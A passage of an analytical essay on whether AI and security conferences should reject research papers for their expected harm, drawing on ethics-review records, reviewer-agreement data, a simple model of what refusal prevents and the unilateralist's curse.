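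A year later Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported a similar pattern in the datasets track. Reviewers flagged 81 papers, and 31 turned out to have ethical problems. The problems were minor in two papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in the other four for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions, which the report on the year does not give. Most of the concerns were about how researchers had gathered data, for instance by copying it from websites without people's consent. That is research-process harm, although the reviewers also discussed the risk of harm from the datasets themselves.

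Many people were still unsure whether NeurIPS could reject a sound paper for an ethical problem alone. Participants asked about this in 2022, although NeurIPS had said in 2020 that it could. Even *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a study of the conference's impact statements and ethics reviews, lists this power among the changes of 2021, but NeurIPS had already rejected four papers on ethical grounds by then. The 2023 chairs reported 502 flagged papers across both tracks but did not say how many they had rejected.

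### What NeurIPS forbids now

NeurIPS has had a code of ethics since 2023, and the current version bars research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". The rule excludes this research because of its downstream impact, even if the science is excellent and done for a lawful army. Reviewers only have to decide whether increasing lethality was the work's main goal.

For the same reason, the ban covers very little. It would not apply to Joseph Redmon's image-recognition algorithm, because he did not design it to kill people. An author who did intend the same work for missiles could describe it as a general method for tracking moving objects.

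A broader clause in the code prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, it would exclude the voice-imitation paper, which makes fraud easier, and most papers on breaking into computer systems. NeurIPS can hardly intend that, because the same code includes instructions for publishing security flaws responsibly, and its separate provision on fraud and impersonation only requires authors to tell readers about the danger. The code "strongly discourages", but does not forbid, work that somebody could use to deny people rights such as privacy or free speech.

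In the 2026 procedure, the ordinary programme committee makes the main decision. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, ethics reviewers comment on a paper and may suggest changes, but they cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it "in extreme cases", however good the science is. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) reserved such rejections for gross violations of the code. It added that in past cases the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

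That invitation makes sense if the authors failed to obtain consent or used a dataset its creators had withdrawn, but much less if the reviewers thought the central result would do more harm than good in any form. NeurIPS may have hoped the authors would leave out a dangerous part, but in the past it probably refused papers more often for faults that authors could correct.

Ordinary reviewers also have some power over papers with ethical problems. The review form lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason to give the lowest score. If authors don't discuss the dual-use implications of their method, the committee may ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage them to try another conference. Reviewers are supposed to reward authors for candor about harm, and the handbook instructs them not to both lower a score and request an ethics review for the same concern.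 If reviewers follow that instruction, it should reduce the hidden penalties suggested by the 2021 acceptance figures.

NeurIPS has come close to what Hecht and colleagues wanted on disclosure. But it has not adopted their view that a conference should publish a candid paper even if everyone agrees that it does net harm. It has no rule requiring rejection either, and its programme chairs may decide such cases as they see fit.

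### Other AI conferences and human-computer interaction

Conferences on language technology and machine learning have mostly used conditional acceptance too. In 2021, NAACL, a leading language technology conference, gave final acceptance to six conditionally accepted papers and rejected one, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). In their revisions, authors again answered questions about the research process, such as how they had collected their data and whether they had obeyed the terms of the websites it came from.

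NAACL (2021) prepared more carefully than most conferences, assembling 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries and publishing advice for authors a month before the deadline. The programme chairs still found the process very hard. They concluded that a programme committee "is not the best group" to check whether research meets ethical standards, and that most of the review should happen before authors submit their papers. An early review could prevent the harm from a dataset altogether, and the researchers behind the voice-imitation paper could at least receive one before they build the program.

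In 2023, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, tried conditional acceptance on five papers that were technically sound but unclear about an ethical question. ICLR (2023) reported that it accepted the other papers in ethics review after clarifications from their authors, or rejected them on technical grounds. It also prioritised papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 for ethics review, so its ethics reviewers spent less time than those at NeurIPS on papers that would be rejected anyway.

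ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing particular to discuss may use the conference's standard sentence. SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction, has an ethics committee that advises reviewers who ask for help. Its advice is not binding, and each conference's programme chairs decide what to publish.

### Security conferences

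A security paper that explains how to break into a product can help a criminal on the day it appears. Hantke and colleagues traced the rules at the four leading security conferences through 99 calls for papers. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, followed by NDSS in 2015 and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves such questions to the chairs of its subject tracks. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the hypocrite commits affair as a reason for the growing interest in ethics, although one called it only a catalyst.

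USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, comes closest to endorsing the refusal of papers because of their expected effects. In its guidelines for 2025, it told researchers and reviewers to acknowledge that the most ethical choice is sometimes "not to publish the research after it is complete". It did not specify how bad the expected effects must be to justify that choice. For dual-use research, such as software that finds security flaws for attackers and defenders alike, it only asked researchers to think broadly about good and bad effects.

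The rule on disclosing security flaws is much more definite. USENIX expects researchers to tell the manufacturer, or whoever else is responsible, as soon as they discover a flaw. If they submit the paper before doing so, without a convincing reason for waiting, the conference may reject it. Suppose a team finds a way to unlock a popular brand of car with a cheap radio, and submits a paper without telling the manufacturer. The experiment on their own car hurts nobody, and the science may be flawless, but the conference can still reject the paper because thieves could use it before the manufacturer has a chance to act.

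Such a rejection is based on impact, but the authors can avoid it by emailing the manufacturer about the attack and then submitting the same paper. The rule therefore gives defenders time, like the delays discussed earlier. It does not cover cases where the manufacturer cannot repair the cars. The authors would then have met the disclosure requirement, and the committee would have to rely on its general power to reject papers for ethical reasons.

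USENIX Security tightened its rules in 2025 by requiring every paper to discuss ethics, which surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report, from the chairs' account, that the rule led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of that year's two submission rounds, mainly because of missing ethics sections. Most of these rejections therefore had nothing to do with harm. A dangerous paper could still go on to full review if it had a well-written ethics section, even when a paper on a harmless encryption method was rejected for lacking one. For the second round, USENIX specified that the discussion needed its own section and gave authors an extra page for it.

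USENIX's 2026 rules were stricter still. Authors had to put a section called "Ethical Considerations" in a particular place, and USENIX warned that it might reject papers without full review even for misnaming the section. Authors also had to say more than in an ordinary impact statement. They had to describe how publication could affect each group of people, now and in the future, and justify their decision to publish, either by weighing harms against benefits or by considering people's rights.

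Authors also had to confirm that they believed their plans after the study, including what they would do after publication, were ethical. If the authors in the 2018 question had faced this requirement and agreed with the reviewers that their paper would do more harm than good, they could honestly have given this confirmation only if they thought it right to publish for some other reason, such as a duty to share every sound result.

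Many researchers disliked the requirement. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of rejections without review. Junior researchers admitted copying their ethics sections from other papers or having a language model write them. Still, more than half of the interviewees said that writing such a section helped them think about their work.

The interviewees broadly agreed that conferences need the power to reject unethical research, though only after talking to the authors. A former chair argued that without this power, people inclined to behave badly would have no reason to stop. Most would apply it even to very important findings. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publication lets many people look for a remedy, not just the authors. Much of this discussion concerned harmful experiments. In those cases the harm has already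 happened by the time reviewers see the paper, so rejection mainly discourages the next team. If the harm would come from publishing the paper, the conference can act before most of it happens.

Some venues have instead published a controversial paper with an ethical statement on its first page, as happened in 2015 with the paper on Encore, a system that measured internet censorship through the browsers of ordinary web users. Critics feared that it put users in repressive countries at risk. One chair interviewed saw such statements as a warning to other researchers, but another senior researcher pointed out that authors often post a version online without the statement. Standards differ between conferences. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four leading venues had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

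USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 conference strongly encourages an ethics section but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of "both the research and the implications" of every submission, and the committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds. It can therefore refuse a paper because of its likely impact, but doesn't have to. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks. If a paper has no ethics section, reviewers can ask for more information, but only if they notice the danger themselves.

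## Can reviewers foresee harm, and do they agree?

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Bengio and colleagues reported that one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Somebody who picked 22 of the 882 papers at random would match an average of about 0.6 of the 23 on the first list (22 × 23 ÷ 882). The two committees both flagged three papers. Chance would produce an overlap that large only about once in fifty tries, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

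Reviewers agree much more about science than about ethics, even after allowing for chance, though still not very well. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, a later analysis of the experiment, counts 203 papers that only one committee recommended for acceptance. If each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, as the conference did overall, the second committee accepted roughly half of the papers the first one did.

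Inattention explains part of the difference. Every reviewer has to score the science, but ticking the box to flag a paper is optional. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), still has an optional box. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) counts 107 flagged papers at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, but the conference also grew, and reviewers may be no more consistent about which papers they flag.

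The experiment is only indirect evidence on the 2018 question, because reviewers flag papers for many reasons and didn't have to decide whether a paper would do more harm than good before flagging it.

### Missed papers and false alarms

Two committees can produce such different lists because each misses real problems or because each flags papers that have none. Both happened at NeurIPS. Late in the process, its chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. The voice-imitation paper could easily have been one of those the reviewers missed.

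Some flags may be false alarms. Of the 202 flagged papers that received two ethics reviews, 61% had at least one ethics reviewer who ticked a box to say that there was no ethical issue. Both reviewers ticked the box for about 35% of the 202 papers, only one did for about 26%, and neither did for the remaining 39%.

| Ethics reviewers who said there was no issue | Share of the 202 papers |
|---|---|
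| Both | 35% |
| Only one | 26% |
| Neither | 39% |

The reviewers ticked this box in just under half of their reviews. If they had ticked it at random at that rate, two reviewers would have disagreed on about half of the papers, but they disagreed on only about a quarter. Specialists who have to answer a direct question therefore agree much more often than they would by chance, although these reviewers discussed each paper together and may have influenced each other.

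The reviewers also judged whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of the 202 papers, at least one reviewer said that the authors had not. For 43% of those papers (35% of all 202), the other reviewer thought the authors had acknowledged it adequately. These answers are hard to reconcile with the first set, because at least 17% of the papers must have had two reviewers who saw no issue, at least one of whom said that the authors had not acknowledged it. Some reviewers probably understood the questions differently.

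In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS made public that year, mostly of accepted papers. In 14 of them, the reviewer said that a danger applied to a whole field of research. One reviewer concluded that the possible misuse of image generators was no reason to reject a paper that improved them. Another wanted a paper on learning from medical data to discuss the privacy problems of its general approach. Reviewers can agree on a danger and still disagree about how much of it to attribute to one more paper. Under the definition of net harm, they should count only the harm that the paper adds, which they would have to estimate.

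Reviewers in other fields disagree too. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that university review boards vary widely in their decisions, although they have more practice and a narrower question to answer than conference reviewers who judge downstream impact.

### What authors foresee

Authors know their methods better than reviewers do, so their impact statements are a useful test of foresight. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements in papers published at NeurIPS 2020, which required them. In about 10% of the papers, the authors in effect declined to provide one, for instance by calling it "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative", though this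 is a crude measure of what authors meant.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) closely examines a random sample of 300 of the statements. Authors mentioned bias or fairness in 24% of them and privacy in 19%, but effects on employment in only 6%. In nearly two thirds, they said who might be affected, though they often named only a field such as healthcare. They discussed when the effects might occur in only 31, and rarely said more than that the effects would be immediate or long-term.

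Reviewers can't estimate much harm from such statements. One set of authors described the benefits of their work and then added that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That is true, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge how likely military use is, how much harm it would do, or whether this paper makes any difference.

For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS made the statements optional and asked authors to concentrate on negative effects. About a third of papers included one, and Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. In 33 of them, authors worried about malicious users. They often named familiar dangers such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and at least one mentioned biochemical weapons. In 26 statements, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five they had carried one out. Authors claimed in only two statements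 that the benefits would outweigh the harms, which is the comparison a reviewer would need to judge net harm.

Authors may write so little because they cannot foresee harm or because they have no reason to try. Lack of effort played a part. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half had spent less than an hour on their statement. Authors can write much more when they put in more effort. The longest statement of 2020, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

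But lack of skill matters too. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their proposed projects. Most applicants listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said in interviews that they felt "out of their depth". Those who had considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. Deng and colleagues found misconceptions about societal impact among the company researchers they interviewed, and too little support for assessing it.

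All three studies of impact statements measured what authors wrote. None checked whether the predicted harms happened or whether authors had missed others that did, so the studies can't show how accurate the predictions were. They do show that reviewers will seldom receive an estimate of net harm from authors, who are best placed to start one.

### What security researchers weigh

Security researchers deal with dangerous results more often than most researchers do, but *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Many of those 839 papers contained proofs or improved designs and did not expose a particular flaw or study people. Only 159 papers, or 14% of the total, discussed balancing or reducing harm, while 257 mentioned telling a manufacturer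 about a flaw.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom described ethics as balancing harm against benefit. They often relied on instinct and experience to do this, and several had dropped projects because of ethical doubts. Researchers therefore seem to weigh harms and benefits more than their papers show, perhaps because papers have page limits and the conferences did not yet require an ethics section. But the interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

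Reviewers have to work from what the authors put in the paper. One interviewee thought a reviewer could tell only whether the authors had addressed the ethical issues in their write-up, not whether they had acted ethically. Another, a reviewer who was unsure of the benefits, spoke of having to believe a cryptographer who says some new mathematics will change the world. Benefits matter as much as harms in judging whether research does more harm than good.

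### Predictions of benefit

Hecht and colleagues argue that computing papers already rely on predictions of their effects, because authors justify their work by the good they expect it to do. Reviewers who accept those predictions can't consistently dismiss predictions of harm by objecting that nobody can predict a paper's effects.

This is a good argument for making authors discuss both benefits and harms, at least when they promise more than technical progress. It is a weaker argument for letting reviewers reject papers. A paper whose promised medical benefit never arrives can still contribute a sound result, but the conference loses that result if reviewers reject the paper over a harm that never occurs. And if predictions of benefit are as unreliable as predictions of harm, a verdict based on the difference between them is more uncertain than either prediction.

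Anyone can foresee that fraudsters would use voice-imitation software, but reviewers would have more trouble deciding whether the harm is 100 or 30. Since the paper's benefits are 40, the verdict depends on which figure they choose.

### When harmful papers are rare

In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 sound papers were net harmful, and just over half of the panel's refusals were mistakes. Suppose instead that only five of the 1,000 are net harmful, and that a panel catches 80% of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It then refuses four net harmful papers and about 20 others, so only about 17% of its refusals are right.

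The conference could refuse a paper only if a second panel also judges it harmful. If the two panels err independently, a harmless paper has a 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, chance of being refused, and about 89% of refusals are right. But the conference then catches only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of harmful papers.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the second panel tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. The last three rows of the table show the effect if it repeats the mistake for 10%, 25% or 50% of the harmless papers that the first panel condemned. For simplicity, the number of harmful papers caught stays the same in these rows.

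| Who must condemn the paper | Harmful papers refused, out of 5 | Harmless papers refused, out of 995 | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 4 | 19.9 | 17% |
| Two panels with independent errors | 3.2 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Two panels, 10% of mistakes repeated | 3.2 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Two panels, 25% of mistakes repeated | 3.2 | 5.0 | 39% |
| Two panels, 50% of mistakes repeated | 3.2 | 10.0 | 24% |

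These rates are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without first knowing which papers are net harmful. But they help interpret the NeurIPS experiment. The two independent panels in the example would each flag about 24 papers but agree on fewer than four, an overlap of about 15%. The overlap in the NeurIPS experiment was 13%. So reviewers can be fairly accurate and still have a small overlap when they are looking for something rare.

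That explanation requires most flags to be false alarms, as about 20 of every 24 are in the example. But when pairs of ethics reviewers assessed flagged papers at NeurIPS, both reviewers found no issue in only 35% of them. So unless the ethics reviewers were far too suspicious, the committees must also have missed many papers that deserved a second look, as the keyword search suggests.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

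In December 2019, a NeurIPS poster for *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data* drew angry comments on Twitter. At least two prominent researchers condemned the paper because they thought its program guessed people's politics from their faces. Both withdrew their criticism after someone explained that the program predicted the political leaning of news outlets from the photographs they published. The program could also alter a photograph to suit an outlet's politics, for example by replacing a politician's smile with a scowl. Only one commenter pointed out the real danger, that people could use the program to create slanted images as well as to detect them.

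These critics were reacting to a poster, while a reviewer is supposed to read the paper. But NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read every paper in full in 2021, and Bengio and colleagues reported that the reviewers struggled to judge papers properly without doing so in the short time they had. Two hurried reviewers who misunderstand a title in the same way will agree, and their agreement will make the mistake seem more credible.

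Reviewers who read carefully can still make the same mistakes. They all depend on the authors' account of what the method does. They have read the same news stories, which may be why authors' impact statements so often mention deepfakes and surveillance. Many also come from the same few countries. Ashurst and colleagues found that 67% of the 2020 papers had an author at a North American institution, while only three had one at an African institution. Conferences recruit many reviewers from among their authors, so a panel may know little about how a method would affect people outside those countries.

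One of the security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had run into this problem. An American reviewer objected to a study on the assumption that students share rooms, as they often do in America, but students at that university did not. A second American reviewer could easily have made the same objection. Reviewers can also agree because of their values, and in that case better information would not make them disagree.

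The reviewers in the 2018 question agree, but the value of their agreement depends on who they are and how they reached it. An engineer and a fraud investigator who separately condemn the voice-imitation paper give a conference better evidence than four speech researchers who have discussed it together. A conference could get more independent verdicts by recruiting reviewers from several fields and collecting their estimates before they discuss the paper. Most conferences don't have time for this, although they would need to do it only for the few papers they were considering refusing.

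### Language models as screeners

Conferences could also use software to find papers that reviewers miss. After their keyword search, Bengio and colleagues recommended that future organisers search systematically for papers with common ethical problems. A language model could do this more flexibly than a keyword search, because it could recognise a voice-imitation method even when the paper uses another name for it.

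*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) tests how well language models can suggest possible negative impacts of an AI technology from a description of it. Researchers assessed the suggestions for qualities such as relevance and plausibility. A small model they had trained on harms reported in the news did about as well as a larger one. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one could probably list more dangers than most authors do.

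Such a list would help a reviewer who had overlooked something. It would be much less useful for deciding which papers to refuse, because a model could write a plausible list for almost any paper. Published tests of whether models can identify net-harmful papers are hard to find. Such a test would need papers whose effects were already known, and old papers would be a poor choice because a model may have learned their effects from its training data.

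Asking several models doesn't guarantee independent verdicts either. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that when researchers replace human judges with three models, the models may agree because they share biases. It recommends checking a sample of their answers against human experts. A conference could do this, but its experts would have the blind spots already described. If several conferences relied on the same model, they would tend to reject the same harmless papers, and an author could no longer count on the next conference to correct the mistake.

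## Does refusal prevent the harm?

Refusing a paper that does more harm than good may prevent little of the harm, because the authors can post it online the same day. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what happens to the result afterwards, and on whether the threat of refusal leads other researchers to choose different projects.

### A simple model

Let *N* be the net harm of publishing a paper whose result would otherwise stay secret, and let *q* be the probability that the result becomes public even if the conference refuses it. If the result stays secret, refusal prevents all of *N*. If it becomes public, refusal prevents only the share *a* of *N* that the conference's attention would have added. Let *D* be the harm avoided because refusal deters later projects, and *C* the cost of refusing. Refusal is then worth

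(1 − *q*)*N* + *qaN* + *D* − *C*.

The first two terms are the harm that refusing this one paper prevents. For *N* = 100 they come to the following.

| Probability that the result becomes public anyway (*q*) | Harm prevented if attention adds 10% (*a* = 0.1) | Harm prevented if attention adds 50% (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

The conference's attention matters most when the result is almost certain to get out, because refusal can then prevent little else. That attention could even be useful. If fraudsters would find a preprint anyway, but banks would hear of the method only through a leading conference, *a* is negative and refusal makes things worse.

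For the voice-imitation paper, *N* is 60. At *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1, refusing it would prevent about 11 units of harm. If reviewers allowed for a likely preprint when they scored the paper, they have already worked out the first two terms and should not discount for it again.

### How a refused paper becomes public

Authors whose paper is refused can still post it as a preprint, a version they put online themselves without peer review. arXiv, the largest preprint server, received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It received 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). At the start of October 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each person may submit, to cope with a surge in work produced with AI tools,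 but the limit would hardly affect an author with a single refused paper. These totals show that posting a preprint has become common, though they cover many sciences and don't show how many refused papers end up online.

Some conferences release refused papers themselves. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* reports that ICLR makes all submissions and reviews public after its decisions, while NeurIPS and ICML release a refused paper only if its authors agree. So *q* is 1 at ICLR unless the organisers make an exception for dangerous papers.

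ICLR's openness also lets researchers follow what happens to rejected work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* covers 1,857 papers that reviewers flagged for ethical concerns and that the conference rejected or the authors withdrew. The research team searched a database for similar titles, authors and abstracts, read the likely matches, and found later public versions of 446 papers, or 24%. The true share is probably higher, because authors often change a paper's title or scope, and because nearly half of all the flagged submissions came from the 2026 conference, which left many authors little time to try again.

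Somebody else may make the same discovery. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

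Companies can release a program and announce it themselves without going through a conference. When they do submit papers, the research can quickly become a product. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quartz that much of the work at conferences comes from company laboratories, and that startups can adopt tools whose code researchers have shared.

A method can also reach dangerous users without becoming public. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the published literature leaves out classified research and companies' unpublished work. If a police force already has a secret program for tracking demonstrators, refusing a paper on the same method won't stop that force from using it, though it may keep the method from others.

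For the voice-imitation paper, *q* is probably high because many laboratories work on speech. It would be lower for a method that depends on a rare dataset or very expensive computing. The model also treats a leak after a week the same as a leak after five years, although five years may be enough to prepare a defence.

### The unilateralist's curse

If one conference refuses a paper, its author can submit it to another. Suppose an author is willing to try five conferences with a harmful paper, and each would refuse it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all five refuse it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. The paper therefore has a 67% chance of being published, even though each conference makes the right decision 80% of the time.

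Bostrom and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether it would do good. The person who most overestimates the step's value is the most likely to take it, so the group acts too often, even if nobody is selfish and people underestimate as often as they overestimate. In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

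The 33% figure holds only if the five conferences judge independently. Leading conferences share reviewers, so a paper that one refuses probably has a worse chance at the next. If all five always agreed, they would refuse the harmful paper 80% of the time, but they would also all refuse any harmless paper that one of them refused.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their evidence, demand a higher estimated value before acting alone, or defer to a vote. A vote would greatly help the five conferences. If they all followed the majority of their panels, they would refuse the harmful paper 94% of the time. But letting any single refusal bind all five would allow one mistaken panel to block a good paper everywhere. If each panel wrongly refused 2% of harmless papers, this rule would exclude nearly 10% of them.

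Journals have acted together before. Bostrom and colleagues think a 2003 agreement among journal editors may have reduced the problem for research that could help make biological weapons. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* recommends that AI conferences take a smaller step and require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose any earlier ethics flags in confidence. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the concern afresh. Neither arrangement would stop an author from posting the paper online.

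Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether a general habit of deferring would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, treats this as a concession that history does not support them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. Scientists now win prizes for publishing first, so too much obedience is less of a problem.

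If four conferences have refused a paper and a fifth is inclined to accept it, the fifth may be right, but the four refusals are evidence that it is judging the paper too favorably. It should at least find out why the others refused before relying on its own judgment.

### One conference or the whole field

Every conference can argue that refusing a paper is pointless because somebody else will publish it, but if they all reason this way, they will all publish such papers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore tell researchers to disregard that argument and ask instead which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

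The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose that *q* is 0.9 when one conference refuses alone, and that it would fall to 0.6 if every leading conference refused such papers. With *N* = 100 and *a* = 0.1, each refusal prevents 19 units of harm in the first case and 46 in the second.

But a conference can't assume that the others will join it, and until they do, refusing has the same drawbacks and less benefit. Joliot's group in Paris faced the same choice in 1939, and published. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice is good for anyone designing a rule for the field, but weaker for programme chairs deciding on one paper that they know their rivals will accept.

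### Who makes better use of the result

The size of *N* depends partly on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, argue that attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A gang that could have developed the voice-imitation method itself gains little from the paper, and a fraudster who can't get the program to run gains nothing. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the danger, if the paper prompts more people to work on a remedy, and if a remedy exists that can reach everyone who needs it.

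Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. So security researchers have good reason to publish once the manufacturer has had time to act. Physical systems take longer to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building.

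Social systems can be even harder to repair, and Shevlane and Dafoe give an example much like the voice-imitation paper. Criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change.

A detector of imitated voices might help, but fraudsters could train their own program to evade it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced a program called Grover that writes fake news articles, found that articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. To use a voice detector, a telephone company might also have to monitor everybody's calls, and the detector would sometimes mistake real callers for machines. If fraudsters evade the detector or some companies don't use it, it will prevent less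 of the harm, so the paper is less likely to do more good than harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with reasoning and examples, not measurements. They also deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as restoring a patient's voice, so a method that helps fraudsters more than fraud investigators may still do more good than harm.

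### From conference papers to surveillance patents

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues measured one route from research to use, using papers from a long-running computer vision conference and the patents that cite them. Most of the applications in this collection involve detecting humans, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex's summary for the press. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, an earlier version of the study posted in 2023, made the main findings available about two years before the journal published them.

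The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Nature Asia, and the United States and China produced far more of them than any other country. The papers often called people "objects", which made the possible use for surveillance less obvious.

This is good evidence that people who develop surveillance technology draw on conference research, but it does not show that the papers caused the surveillance. Inventors and patent examiners cite papers partly to record what was already known. Computer vision also grew hugely over those decades, which by itself would increase the number of papers cited in surveillance patents.

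The study can't show how much a refusal would have achieved either, because it doesn't compare accepted papers with rejected ones. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing papers that a conference narrowly accepted with similar papers that it narrowly rejected and that were then posted online. If inventors cited the accepted papers much more often in patents, the conference's attention would matter a good deal. The comparison would still miss fraudsters, who don't apply for patents.

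### Whether researchers change course

A refusal could do more good through *D* than through the paper itself, if it persuades other researchers not to start similar projects. Joseph Redmon is the best-known example of a researcher who changed course. His three papers on YOLO, his image-recognition algorithm, have more than 25,000 citations. In 2020, during the argument over the new NeurIPS impact statements, he said he had stopped computer vision research because of its military and surveillance uses.

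Redmon left the field after great success because he disliked what people were doing with his work, not because his papers were refused. His example is therefore weak evidence that refusing papers would deter anybody. Other researchers also kept developing YOLO without him. When somebody else takes over a project, deterring the first researcher prevents only the harm that would have occurred during the delay.

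*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* offers broader evidence from 446 papers that had drawn an ethical concern and had a later public version. Of these, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern, and 153 changed mainly in wording. In the other 76 (17%), the authors had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's identities or adding safety tests, though some of those changes may have had other causes. A closer reading of 25 cases found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. One author said in an interview that review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

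These results make a large *D* look less likely, but they don't rule it out. In most of the cases the team read closely, only one reviewer raised the ethical concern while the others discussed technical matters, so the authors could easily conclude that their paper was not rejected on ethical grounds. An explicit refusal on impact grounds might affect them more. The study also could not count researchers who abandoned a project after a flag or never began one because they expected trouble, and *D* depends mainly on those people.

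### Review before funding

An earlier review can influence a project while its plan can still change. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues asked the researchers behind all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to a review panel's concerns before they received funding. The panel could recommend against funding a project, but in the end it supported all 41.

In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the smaller projects, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The effect looks smaller in the interviews with 16 researchers. Four could name something they had changed, and six more expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. One changed the main research question to put privacy first. Another might have made changes, but had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

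All of this evidence is self-reported by the researchers. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants had applied for the grants partly because the scheme included the review.

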